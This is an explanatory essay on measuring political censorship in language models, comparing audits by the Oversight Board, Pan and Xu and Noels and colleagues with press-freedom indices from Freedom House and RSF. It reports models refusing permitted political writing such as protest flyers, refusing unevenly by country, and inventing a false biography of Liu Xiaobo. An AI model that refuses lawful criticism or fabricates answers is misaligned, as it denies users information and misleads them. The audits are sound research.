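# How to Compare Political Censorship Across Language Models, Countries and Languages

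## Censorship audits of language models and the media-freedom indices that preceded them

A censorship audit of a language model is a test in which researchers send the model planned requests about politics and record what it refuses to write, leaves out or slants. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek build chatbots, search tools and office software on these models, so a refusal in the model can appear in every product that uses it. Press-freedom organisations have long worked on the related problem of expressing a country's treatment of its journalists as a number. Freedom House, a non-governmental organisation in Washington, began rating press freedom in 1980, and the Paris-based Reporters Without Borders (RSF) has published a yearly ranking since 2002 (Becker and Vlad,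 2015, *Methodological Issues in Measuring Media Freedom In A Global Context*).

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a typical audit by the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that rules on content decisions at Meta. In March 2026 the Board tested ten commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, by asking each five times per leader for a protest flyer criticising that leader. Sonnet wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump, all five about King Charles III and one about Lai Ching-te, the elected president of Taiwan. It wrote none about Xi Jinping, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia or the king of Thailand. Some of the refusals cited a rule against such material about any political leader, which the flyers about Trump and Charles contradict.

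Whether this is evidence of censorship depends on several things. The easiest to check is chance, since a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If Sonnet had been equally willing to write about Trump and Xi, it would have written all five flyers about Trump and none of the five about Xi at most once in 1,024 such trials. Sonnet wrote three of five flyers about Shigeru Ishiba, then Japan's prime minister. If the two refusals had been scattered at random over the ten attempts for Trump and Ishiba, both would have fallen on the same leader four times in nine, so we can't conclude from these figures that the model protects Ishiba more than Trump.

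The requests would also have to differ only in the leader they name. Xi and Trump differ in office, in how much English text discusses them, and in what happens to people who protest against them. Sonnet's refusals about Xi and the Thai king mentioned putting people at risk. A rule against exposing protesters to arrest would produce the same number of refusals as a rule against criticising Xi.

A model may also refuse out of general caution, a tendency to refuse sensitive requests of every kind. Claude Opus 4.1, another model in the same audit, refused 47.5% of requests for critical flyers and poems about Chile, Japan, the UK and the US. A refusal from Opus about China, taken alone, is therefore very weak evidence that it treats China differently from other countries.

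The hardest condition concerns the cause. "Censorship" ordinarily implies a government that wants something suppressed, but the Oversight Board states that it could not determine why the models behaved as they did. Possible causes include the training text, later training that makes models cautious, and deliberate restrictions. Taiwan does not punish criticism of its president, so its results are hard to explain by the simplest account, that models have absorbed each country's speech laws. The model may have picked up Beijing's sensitivities from its training text, but the audit did not test this. It is therefore useful to call any systematic restriction or tilting of what a model says about politics "political content control", whatever its cause, and to reserve "censorship" for the part that can be traced to government demands.

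### The parts of a test

The Oversight Board wrote seven prompt templates with blanks for the country and the target. Two asked for critical material (a flyer and a satirical limerick), three for a yes-or-no opinion, and two for content that justified or satirised violence. The Board filled in each template for four targets in each of ten countries or territories, then sent every prompt five times to each of ten models. Of the 14,000 requests, 476 failed for technical reasons.

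Before the prompt, a model usually receives a system prompt, a standing instruction that an app's users never see. Companies use system prompts to set the tone and rules of their products, and auditors can write their own. In its system prompt, the Board told each model that it was a helpful assistant and should follow the user's instructions exactly. If that wording had any effect, it probably reduced refusals, so an audit with no system prompt, or a stricter one, could report higher refusal rates for the same model.

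Sampling temperature controls how random a model's answers are. A model writes one word fragment at a time, choosing from a list of candidates according to their probabilities, and a temperature of T raises the odds between any two candidates to the power 1/T. If an opening that leads to a flyer is three times as likely at temperature 1 as one that leads to a refusal, the model will refuse a quarter of the time. At temperature 0.5, the odds become nine to one and refusals fall to a tenth. Refusals disappear as the temperature nears zero, so an auditor working at that setting would report that the model never refuses, even though users at temperature 1 would be refused a quarter of the time. The Board used 1.0, a common default, which is why it needed the five repetitions.

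Auditors can test a model through the consumer app or website, which includes the company's own system prompt, filters and search functions, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to the model more or less directly. The Oversight Board used the APIs of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, on servers mostly in the United States, from an internet address in Australia, and switched off the extra content filters that both services offer. Its findings therefore concern the underlying models, and the Board states that it did not try to simulate what app users experience. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, a report for the Associated Press, nevertheless presented the flyer result as the behaviour of "Anthropic's chatbot". The chatbot may well behave the same way, but that would need to be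 tested separately.

A refusal, in the narrow sense, is an answer that openly declines the request, or a block by the service. The Board also counted as refusals answers that discussed both sides when the prompt demanded a yes or a no, and limericks that contained no criticism. Many researchers would call these answers evasions, because the model responded without doing what the prompt asked. The wider definition is defensible, but it means the Board's percentages cannot be compared with those of an audit that counts only open refusals.

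Coding 13,524 answers by hand would take a long time, so auditors increasingly use a judge model, a language model that codes or rates the answers of another. The Oversight Board's staff labelled 1,090 answers by hand and used them to build seven automatic classifiers, one per template, on the CoPE model. They then tested the classifiers on 390 new answers, which two people had coded without seeing each other's decisions or the classifiers'. The classifiers got 380 right, or 97%. The human coders agreed almost completely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.964 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give).

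Those figures measure reliability, which is whether a second measurement or a second coder gives the same result. Validity is whether the measure captures what it claims to. An alpha of 0.964 means that two careful coders will classify the same answer the same way. It doesn't show whether the number of answers in a category reflects censorship, protectiveness towards protesters or general caution, and high reliability can make a measure of the wrong thing seem more trustworthy than it is.

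### Comparing models, countries and languages

Audits attempt three comparisons, and a design that works for one can fail for another.

A comparison between models sends the same prompts to each model under the same conditions. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, for instance, put questions about Chinese politics to models made in China and elsewhere. The main difficulty is that models differ in general caution, so raw refusal rates can rank them incorrectly on political censorship. In the Oversight Board's results for flyers and limericks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 23% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 24% of those about countries with restrictive ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 1% and 30%. GPT-5.2 had the higher overall refusal rate, at roughly 23% against 15%, but the relevant measure for political censorship is the gap between the two groups of countries, which was 1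 percentage point for GPT-5.2 and 29 for Gemini. A comparison between models therefore needs control questions, on which no political restriction is expected, to establish each model's baseline.

A comparison between countries as subjects keeps the model and language fixed and changes the country, leader or institution that the prompt is about. A model's general caution matters less in this design because the same model answers about every country, but the choice of countries and targets matters more. In its flyer test, the Oversight Board compared five places that actively enforce laws against criticising authority (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that lack such laws or leave them unenforced (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). It included monarchies in both groups so that reluctance to criticise monarchs would not be mistaken for reluctance to criticise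 repressive states. Across all ten models, the refusal rate for critical flyers and limericks was 14% for the permissive group and 34% for the restrictive one.

The gap disappeared on the other tasks. Models refused to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups, and they almost always refused the violent content (94% for permissive countries, 92% for restrictive ones). An auditor who asked only for opinions would have found no difference, and one who asked only for flyers would have found a larger difference than the Board found with flyers and limericks combined. Anyone comparing countries across two audits therefore needs to check first that both set the same kind of task.

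To compare languages, researchers ask the same question in two or more of them. Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh did this with questions about Russian politics in Russian, Ukrainian and English, and Sander Noels and colleagues asked models from several countries about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Tang describes a study by the sociologist Hannah Waight and others, published in *Nature* in May 2026, in which the researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. The chatbot answered in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on how one defines democracy.

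That pair of answers may show slant. The researchers argue that text under government influence shapes what models learn in a language, though they found no evidence that any government had set out to change what chatbots say. But translation also alters questions, since a word like "democracy" has different official and everyday uses in English and in Chinese. A model may also write worse in one of the two languages, and the people or judge models that code the answers may be stricter in one of them. The design needs measurement equivalence, which means that the same score has the same meaning in each language. The Oversight Board avoided the problem by asking everything in English. This made its country comparison cleaner but left out the languages most people would use to ask the question in eight of the ten places, all but the UK and the US.

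### How a media-freedom index arrives at a number

Press freedom has no natural unit, so an index has to construct one. Freedom of the Press, which Freedom House published until 2017, is the clearest example. According to Freedom House's *Freedom of the Press Research Methodology* (2017), the index consisted of 23 questions in three groups: the legal environment (up to 30 points), the political environment (up to 40) and the economic environment (up to 30). More points meant less freedom. A question about self-censorship carried 0 to 4 points, and one about how far the government or a partisan interest determines news content carried 0 to 10. Each question came with a list of narrower ones to guide the scorer, such as whether unspoken rules keep journalists from pursuing certain stories.

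According to Becker and Vlad, Freedom House chose one person with knowledge of each country to draft answers to all 23 questions. Analysts, academic advisers and staff then reviewed the draft scores at regional meetings, where they could check whether a country's score made sense beside its neighbours'. Freedom House also compared the results with the previous year's and reviewed them across regions. By 2017 the process involved more than 90 analysts and seven regional meetings, and covered 199 countries and territories.

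A country's points added up to a total between 0 and 100, which placed it in one of three bands: Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Most people remember the bands, and a small change in score can attract wide attention when it moves a country from one band to another. Burgess (2010), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, recounts how Italy's score worsened by three points to 32 in 2009. Since Free ended at 30, Italy became Partly Free, and critics of Silvio Berlusconi, the prime minister and media owner, used the new label as statistical proof in a debate that reached the European Parliament. Becker and Vlad report that scores clustered at or near 30 and 60, the two boundaries between bands, which suggests that some raters chose the band first and the number afterwards.

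RSF uses many more questions and more respondents. Its current methodology, *Methodische Hinweise zur Erstellung der Rangliste der Pressefreiheit* (2026), defines press freedom as the ability of journalists to choose, produce and spread news in the public interest without political, economic, legal or social interference and without threats to their physical or mental safety. Journalists, researchers and human-rights defenders answer a questionnaire available in 25 languages. It has 124 questions and sub-questions under five headings: political context (35), legal framework (26), economic context (26), sociocultural context (22) and safety (15). Each heading is scored from 0 to 100 (best), and the five scores count equally towards the total. Because there are fewer sociocultural questions than political ones, each sociocultural question affects the total more.

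RSF's staff add a count of their own. A tally of abuses against journalists and media outlets makes up a third of the safety score, and so a fifteenth of the total. RSF's *Méthodologie détaillée du Classement mondial de la liberté de la presse* (2022) gives the formula:

abuse score = 100 / (1 + x), where x = 0.15 × (weighted sum of abuses) / log₁₀(population)

A killing has a weight of 100, an abduction 50, a detention between 25 and 50 depending on its length, and an assault or an arrest 1. If one journalist is killed in a country of ten million people and RSF records nothing else that year, the logarithm is 7, x is about 2.14, and the abuse score drops from 100 to about 32, which lowers the country's total by about 4.5 points. A second killing would lower the abuse score by only 13 more points, to about 19. Population makes little difference because the formula uses its logarithm. With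 one killing, a country of a hundred million would have an abuse score of about 35.

Countries are then grouped into bands and ranked by their totals. RSF's *Rangliste der Pressefreiheit 2026* (2026) puts Norway first, Japan 62nd, the United States 64th, Chile 70th, Thailand 92nd and Cambodia 151st. Ranks show the order of countries but not how far apart their scores are, and a country can move up because others fell. In its commentary on the same edition, RSF (2026) leads with the finding that, for the first time in the history of the index, more than half of all countries are in the two worst bands.

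Freedom on the Net, which Freedom House still publishes, covers speech and access online. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* sets out 21 questions, with obstacles to access worth 25 points, limits on content 35 and violations of users' rights 40. A higher score means more freedom, the reverse of Freedom of the Press. One sub-question asks whether laws or court decisions oblige generative AI systems, among others, to restrict access to material. In earlier editions, outside authors drafted the scores and defended them at regional meetings, much as they did for Freedom of the Press. For the 2025 edition, which covered 72 countries, Freedom House staff reviewed the scores because of budget constraints, and outside experts checked them for a majority of countries. Citing the 2026 edition, Hendrix and Jahangir (2026) report in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put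 Internet Freedom Under Pressure* that global internet freedom fell for the sixteenth year running and that only 9.1% of internet users live in countries rated Free.

| Index | Who answers | Best score | Bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of the Press (2017) | One analyst per country, then regional meetings | 0 | Free 0–30; Partly Free 31–60; Not Free 61–100 |
| Freedom on the Net (2025) | Freedom House staff, with outside experts for most countries | 100 | Free 70–100; Partly Free 40–69; Not Free 0–39 |
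| RSF's index (2026) | Specialists on press freedom, plus RSF's tally of abuses | 100 | Good from 85; satisfactory from 70; problematic from 55; difficult from 40; very serious below 40 |

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, combines expert ratings with a statistical model instead of a review meeting. It aims for at least five experts on each question about a country. They work separately and choose from a short ordered list of answers, for example on whether government attempts to censor the media are routine or rare. Some experts are stricter than others, so the model estimates each expert's strictness and consistency along with the country's score. V-Dem publishes the score with a margin of uncertainty, so users can see when two countries are too close to tell apart.

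For the African Media Barometer, ten to twelve experts discuss 39 indicators as a panel before scoring them, according to The Communication Initiative's *Media Freedom Indices*, which summarises a guide by the media researcher Laura Schneider. Schneider's main criticism of media-freedom indices is that a few experts, mostly from Western countries, often decide the ratings. Researchers still dispute how much this distorts the scores.

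### Why the indices matter to the audits

Media-freedom indices are a precedent for the design of language-model audits. An auditor who writes prompts, has people or a judge model code the answers, and adds up the codes into a score for each model is building an index, and faces most of the same decisions about who codes, who reviews and where to draw the lines between categories. An audit has an advantage over indices that depend on what experts believe about a country, because it collects the model's own output, which other researchers can read and code again. They can also rerun the prompts, as long as the company keeps that version of the model available.

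Media-freedom indices have existed for longer than audits of language models, and their scores already inform decisions about aid. De Frutos and Giannone (2018), in *Mudanças metodológicas e desafios na medição da liberdade de informação*, report that World Bank researchers drew on the Freedom of the Press index in papers that help determine how much aid a country receives, and that the US government made it one of the eligibility tests for its Millennium Challenge aid programme. Governments and companies that buy AI models could come to use audit scores similarly, whatever caveats the auditors attach.

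The audits also use the indices as data. All five of the Oversight Board's restrictive countries were rated Not Free in both Freedom on the Net and Freedom in the World, Freedom House's survey of political rights and civil liberties, and the Board used the free-expression items in the two surveys as a proxy for whether a country actively enforces its speech laws. The figures of 14% and 34% therefore depend partly on Freedom House's scoring. The division would look less obvious under RSF's ranking, where Thailand, in the restrictive group, is 22 places from Chile, in the permissive group, but 59 places from Cambodia, which is also in the restrictive group. Freedom on the Net now covers legal restrictions on generative AI, so an auditor who compares a model's refusals with that index may be using a score that already reflects the rules behind those refusals.

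## What counts as political content control

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) defines censorship narrowly, as restrictions that a government legally compels companies to carry out. An auditor using this definition has to rule out a company's own neutrality policy, general caution, slant from the training text and a model's lack of knowledge, since each can produce similar answers.

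### Telling the causes apart

The best evidence of a government mandate is a statute, a regulator's order or a company's own disclosure. A model's outputs can support that evidence, for example if refusals begin when a rule takes effect, or if the version sold in one country refuses questions that the export version answers. But a company that guesses what a government wants could train its model to give the same refusals without being told to, so outputs alone can't show whether there was an order.

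A neutrality policy should apply to every government, including that of the company's home country. Anthropic says publicly that it trains Claude to be even-handed, and when the Oversight Board asked for opinions, the Claude models tended to offer facts or several perspectives instead. But Sonnet refused to write some protest flyers and wrote others about Trump, which doesn't fit such a policy. A company may also apply a policy evenly but have adopted it to avoid trouble with one government. The models' answers would not reveal this political origin.

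General caution extends beyond politics, so researchers can detect it by asking sensitive questions that have no political content. It can be mistaken for slant. When the Board asked models whether there were good reasons to join a protest, it counted "no" as favourable to the government. Models answered "no" 232 times about restrictive countries and mentioned risk in their reasoning in 133 of those cases (57%), compared with 18 of 145 (12%) for permissive countries. Many of these answers look more like concern for the user's safety than approval of the government, though the Board warns that a model's stated reasons do not reliably explain its answer.

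A model can also absorb slant from its training text without anyone at the company choosing it. Such slant should vary with the language of the prompt and already be present before the company trains the model to behave as an assistant. Researchers can check the earlier version only if the company releases it. As a rougher clue, the Board suggests that weak tendencies may come from training text and consistent ones from later training. That is plausible, but if every source in a language leaves out the same event, the model's answers will be consistent too.

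An auditor can often rule out ignorance by repeating a question. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models frequently gave false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally gave correct ones, so the models had the knowledge. Proving ignorance is much harder. If a model answers correctly 5% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that ten attempts will all fail, and an auditor needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one correct answer. A model that never answers correctly may lack the knowledge, or its training may have suppressed the answer completely.

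### Hard and soft censorship

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) first define censorship as deliberate. They then note that intent is often impossible to assess, and use the word even where intent is not established. They therefore measured political content control, whatever its cause.

Political censorship by language models can be divided into hard and soft forms. Hard censorship is an open refusal, a placeholder or an entirely off-topic reply. Soft censorship is an answer that leaves out or plays down something important, such as a description of Stalin that doesn't mention the accusations of mass killing. The distinction matters to users because they can at least tell from a refusal that something is missing.

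The researchers asked 14 models to "Tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, in each of the six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish) that the model supported. Seven of the models were American, three Chinese, two Russian, one French and one Israeli. A judge model compared each answer with the person's Wikipedia page and marked it as a match, a mismatch or a refusal. Of the 156,486 answers, 3.3% were refusals and 8.8% were hallucinations, or made-up answers.

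Noels and colleagues sorted the refusals by form, as a clue to what produced them. In an error refusal, the service returns an error message instead of an answer. A canned refusal repeats the same text word for word in reply to many questions. Both suggest a filter outside the model. The remaining refusals, which the model words differently each time, more probably come from its training. Some of these only state that the model doesn't know the person, so they may reflect ignorance.

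Sberbank's GigaChat refused 33.5% of the time in Russian and 7.5% in English, and nearly all its refusals were canned. Refusal rates also varied with the birthplace of the person in question:

| Model (company) | Born in China | Born in Russia | Born in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 5.8% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 6.7% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Wenxiaoyan (Baidu) | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
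| GigaChat (Sberbank) | 15.8% | 38.1% | 16.0% |
| YandexGPT (Yandex) | 21.1% | 30.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini with default filters (Google) | 0.9% | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1.2% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Noels and colleagues conclude that censorship is mostly tailored to a company's domestic audience. The Russian figures are the strongest evidence for this. DeepSeek's 5.8% refusal rate for people born in China is based on only 57 people, or roughly 20 refusals across six languages, and many of the other models show no domestic pattern. Gemini does show one, but in English nearly all the refusals from the filtered version were error messages, while an unfiltered version refused almost nothing. The two runs used different versions of Gemini, but the error messages make the filter the likely cause. So a model can be most restrictive about its own country's politicians without any sign of a government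 order.

Soft censorship is harder to measure because it requires a standard for what a complete answer would contain. Noels and colleagues based their standard on agreement between models. A second judge model recorded whether each answer praised or accused the person in connection with items on three lists: international crimes, the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. If at least 80% of the models with a valid answer made the same point, leaving it out counted as an omission.

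By this measure, Wenxiaoyan's answers to English prompts omitted a widely reported criminal accusation for three of nine people born in China. It never refused to discuss people born there, so the researchers suggest that it omits information where other models refuse to answer. But nine people is a very small sample, and Wenxiaoyan omitted such accusations almost as often for people born in Africa (28% of 64). Its answers are also shorter than those of most models, and shorter answers leave out more on any subject.

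The 80% rule can also miss an omission that all the Chinese models share. If all 14 models answer in English and the three Chinese ones leave out a fact that the other eleven mention, agreement is only 11 out of 14, or 79%, so the method records no omission. Noels and colleagues acknowledge the opposite error, that a mostly Western panel may exaggerate omissions by models from elsewhere.

### A legal mandate: China's Interim Measures

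China's rules are the clearest case of a government demand, because they are public. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. It also bans the promotion of terrorism and ethnic hatred, which many countries restrict. The ban on harming the nation's image is much broader and could cover almost any criticism of the government.

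Under Article 14, a company that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. Article 17 requires services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and a regulatory filing. By November 2025, 611 services had completed the registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. Regulators can suspend a service whose provider refuses to make corrections.

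*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a supporting document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets numerical targets for refusals. A company must write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. In random samples of at least 300 questions from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and at most 5% of the permitted ones. The permitted questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

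An audit that counts only refusals would miss part of what the rules require. The 5% limit pushes companies to make their models answer questions about the political system, and other provisions restrict what those answers may contain. A model can comply by leaving out information and slanting its answers, so a low refusal rate on Chinese history isn't evidence that the model discusses it freely.

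TC260's document also covers the training text. Companies may not train on information that China's cybersecurity rules block, or use any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". Slant in the training text can therefore come from a government demand, and when companies filter an event out of the text, the model's answers about it will look like ignorance.

It is less clear how strictly the authorities enforce these requirements. Pan and Xu cite a 2025 campaign in which the internet regulator reported that companies, including 360, had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. But the translators of the People's Republic of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a later national standard on the same subject, are unsure whether the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update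 their models.

The Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they did not cover the Oversight Board's test of DeepSeek's models, which it ran from Australia on Google's cloud service. DeepSeek-V3.2 still favoured China's leaders and institutions in all 60 of its answers to opinion questions about them. DeepSeek may train one model for use inside and outside China, but this is an inference, and the answers aren't enough to confirm it.

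Governments may also frame a demand as protection against bias. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, sought comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026), a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, calls the premise speculative and notes that all but one of the agency's examples are hypothetical. If a company did change its model's answers to satisfy the agency, people could disagree about whether the change was censorship or correction, depending on whether they thought the original answers were distorted.

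### Four hard cases

A model that declines to write political flyers about any country is exercising political content control, because it withholds political criticism, but its refusals give no reason to suspect a particular government. GPT-5.2 came close to such even treatment, with nearly equal refusal rates for permissive and restrictive countries. It probably also treated Taiwan much like the other permissive countries, although a table in the Oversight Board's report shows it refusing 42.5% of requests about Taiwan and 28.2% of those about the others. The table is probably mislabelled, since those figures average 31% and the report's text gives 23% for permissive countries. The row labelled GPT-5 mini (25.0% and 22.4%) does average 23%, and the Gemini and DeepSeek rows also match the text only if their labels are swapped.

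A model may also give both sides when the user has asked for a yes or a no. When the Board asked whether the president of Turkey had done a good job, Sonnet replied that it could not give a simple yes or no, and xAI's Grok 4 Fast replied "No." Answers that weigh both sides do not follow the instruction, but they may well contain more information than Grok's one word. If a model gives such answers only about certain governments, that is evidence of unequal treatment. Gemini 3 Pro declined to give opinions more often about restrictive countries than about permissive ones, while Sonnet did the opposite.

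In Pan and Xu's tests, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu count such false answers as a sign of censorship because they withhold correct information and make it harder to obtain. Noels and colleagues would have excluded the answer as a hallucination because they reason that companies are unlikely to train models to make things up. This choice has large effects, since Noels and colleagues excluded more than twice as many answers for hallucination as they counted as refusals.

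Reporters Without Borders tested three Chinese chatbots, and none gave any information about Liu. The reply quoted in its report, *Controlling information in the age of AI*, is a stock sentence proposing a change of subject, which suggests a filter. An invented biography is harder to interpret because it could come from suppression or ignorance. To find out which, an auditor would have to repeat the question many times and compare the answers with those about equally famous people who are not politically sensitive.

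The last case is a model that cites a foreign law. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer about the king of Thailand for a user in Australia, on the grounds that it could not violate lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult a monarch. The model could have learned to associate the king with the law from news reports, even though this looks like the plainest censorship of the four cases. It also wrote all five flyers about Turkey's president, although Turkey also enforces laws against criticising authority. The Board warns that such results could amount to "censorship-by-proxy". The refusal reproduced a Thai restriction outside Thailand, but the Board's data does not show that Thailand asked Google for it.

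### What the model should have done

Whether these answers are faults depends on the norm used to judge them. The Oversight Board uses international human rights law. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information, and the UN committee that interprets the treaty considers it incompatible with laws that punish criticism of the government. Under this norm, a lèse-majesté law can't justify Gemini's refusal, even when the user is in Bangkok.

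However, the treaty binds states rather than companies such as Google, so the Board relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. These give companies a responsibility to respect human rights and to look for ways to honour them when governments make conflicting demands. These principles support a strong objection to a company that helps a government silence its critics. It is less clear that a company fails to respect a right when it declines to write flyers for anyone, because users can still write their own.

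A second possible norm is that the model applies the speech restrictions of the user's country and no other government's. Companies have practical reasons to prefer this, since they can face penalties where they do business. Social media companies already use geo-blocking, which hides a post in the country that bans it and leaves it visible elsewhere. Under this norm, Gemini's answer would be acceptable in Thailand but wrong in Australia. But the norm also permits any censorship that is legal, so a chatbot in Beijing could refuse to discuss Liu Xiaobo without violating it. The invented biography would be harder to defend, because China's Measures also ban "fake and harmful information" and require providers to improve accuracy.

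An auditor can avoid judging laws by checking whether a model treats all governments equally. This is the easiest norm to test, but a model can satisfy it by refusing everyone, which may hurt a small protest group more than a government with press officers to write its material. The risk to users may also differ by country. If a flyer could send its author to prison in one country but not in another, a company has some reason to respond differently, though much less if the user lives safely abroad.

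### Whether only governments can restrict speech

Press-freedom researchers also disagree about whose restrictions should count. Sapiezynska and Lagos (2016), in *Media Freedom Indexes in Democracies*, argue that RSF and Freedom House measure mainly freedom from government interference. They draw on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative freedom, the absence of obstacles, and positive freedom, the ability to act. People whose government bans nothing have negative freedom of speech, but little positive freedom if a few companies own the newspapers and never print their views.

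Chile is one of the paper's two test cases. Two groups controlled almost 90% of national newspaper circulation, and 67% of Chilean journalists perceived heavy restriction from the market and advertising. RSF nevertheless ranked Chile 33rd of 178 countries in 2010. Of the 43 questions in its questionnaire, 14 concerned violence against journalists or their imprisonment, and none concerned concentrated ownership. The next edition added a question on ownership, worth at most 3 of 249 points. Chile then fell to 80th, mainly because of attacks on journalists and arrests during student protests, and recovered to 60th after the protests subsided. Freedom House likewise gave concentrated ownership at most 3 of its 100 points.

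RSF has since addressed part of this criticism. In 2013 it added questions about advertisers' influence and owners' conflicts of interest, and economic conditions now make up a fifth of its total score. Sapiezynska and Lagos welcomed the 2013 changes but objected that the questionnaire still neglected citizens' own access to the media and had no questions about public policies to promote pluralism.

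There is a good case for the narrow approach. Sapiezynska and Lagos themselves accept that it follows from human rights law, which places the duty on states. States, unlike newspaper owners, can also imprison reporters. And a score that combines arrests with advertising pressure is hard to interpret, because a government could offset arrests in its score by funding a good public broadcaster.

For language models, the narrow definition would exclude many of the restrictions that auditors find. It would leave out Gemini's refusals about American politicians, for which Noels and colleagues identify no government order, although the user loses the same information whether or not a government ordered the refusal. It would also leave out the effect of market concentration, since one company's policy can restrict every product built on its model. But the narrow definition is needed to assign responsibility,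 so auditors can report all the restrictions and mark those for which there is evidence of a government demand.

An audit also has to name its norm, because the same answer can pass one and fail another:

| Answer | Human rights law | User's local law | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines flyers about every government | Disputed | Passes | Passes |
| Gives both sides about every government | Passes | Passes in Australia; may fail in China | Passes |
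| Invents a dissident's biography, despite having the facts | Fails | Fails in China, at least on paper | Fails if comparable people get accurate ones |
| Cites Thai lèse-majesté law | Fails | Fails in Australia; passes in Thailand | Fails if other monarchs get flyers |

The choice of norm can reverse a ranking. Under equal treatment, GPT-5.2 does far better than Gemini 3 Pro, which mainly refused requests about restrictive countries. Under a strict reading of the human-rights norm, every refusal to write political criticism counts as a failure, and Gemini does better because it refused less often overall.

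## Choosing comparable prompts for different countries

The choice of questions can change a result as much as the choice of norm. An auditor can't sample politically sensitive questions at random, as a pollster can sample adults from a register, because people can ask endless questions about politics and disagree about which ones are sensitive. Every refusal rate is therefore measured on a list of questions that someone chose.

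Published refusal rates differ widely, partly because studies use different prompts. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, tested OpenAI's models and DeepSeek on 421 topics and found refusal rates between 1.2% and 3.9%. In the same year, Pan and Xu measured a rate of about 36% for DeepSeek on 145 questions about Chinese politics. The tasks also differed, since Dai and colleagues asked the models to repeat passages from Wikipedia. More recently, the *Cross-National Audit*, an online project on state media's influence on language models, reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of its prompts. Because those prompts differed from Pan and Xu's, the similar rate isn't evidence that DeepSeek's restrictions have stayed the same.

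Some auditors choose questions because they expect refusals. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 queries meant to trigger the filters of five Chinese chatbot services. They hoped some queries would be blocked and others permitted. This was a sensible way to locate the filters, which was their aim, but the share of the 80 queries that a service blocks is weak evidence of how often its ordinary users are blocked.

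### Pan and Xu's 145 questions

Pan and Xu relied less on intuition. They based their questions on three records of what the Chinese government suppresses, and their published list gives the source of each question. Fourteen questions concern events that earlier research found had been censored on social media. Another 57 come from Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, which are less direct evidence of what censors remove because they record abuses rather than deletions. The other 74 come from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government blocked individually before blocking the whole edition in 2015. Nearly every question consists of "Please tell me about" followed by a topic, such as the Great Firewall, Falun Gong or the mass detentions in Xinjiang.

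Pan and Xu put the questions to four Chinese models and five from the United States, testing DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025 and the other seven in 2023. They held 100 conversations with almost every model and asked all 145 questions in each conversation, in random order. A short answer counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know". This rule agreed with human and machine coders more than 90% of the time. Pan and Xu also counted answers that were completely inaccurate, meaning that they missed the key facts. When they asked in Chinese, the results were as follows (ranges cover different temperature settings):

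| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 21–23% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 9% |
| Llama2, "uncensored" version | 2.8% | Not measured |
| GPT-4 | 1.6–2.4% | 10–11% |
| Llama2 | 1.3% | Not measured |
| GPT-4o | 0–0.1% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 6–7% |

The gap between the two groups is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller gaps are less certain, because asking the same 145 questions a hundred times doesn't add new questions. Pan and Xu's regression treats each question as one observation, which gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points for the difference between two models. DeepSeek's lead of 4 or 5 points over Ernie Bot falls within that margin.

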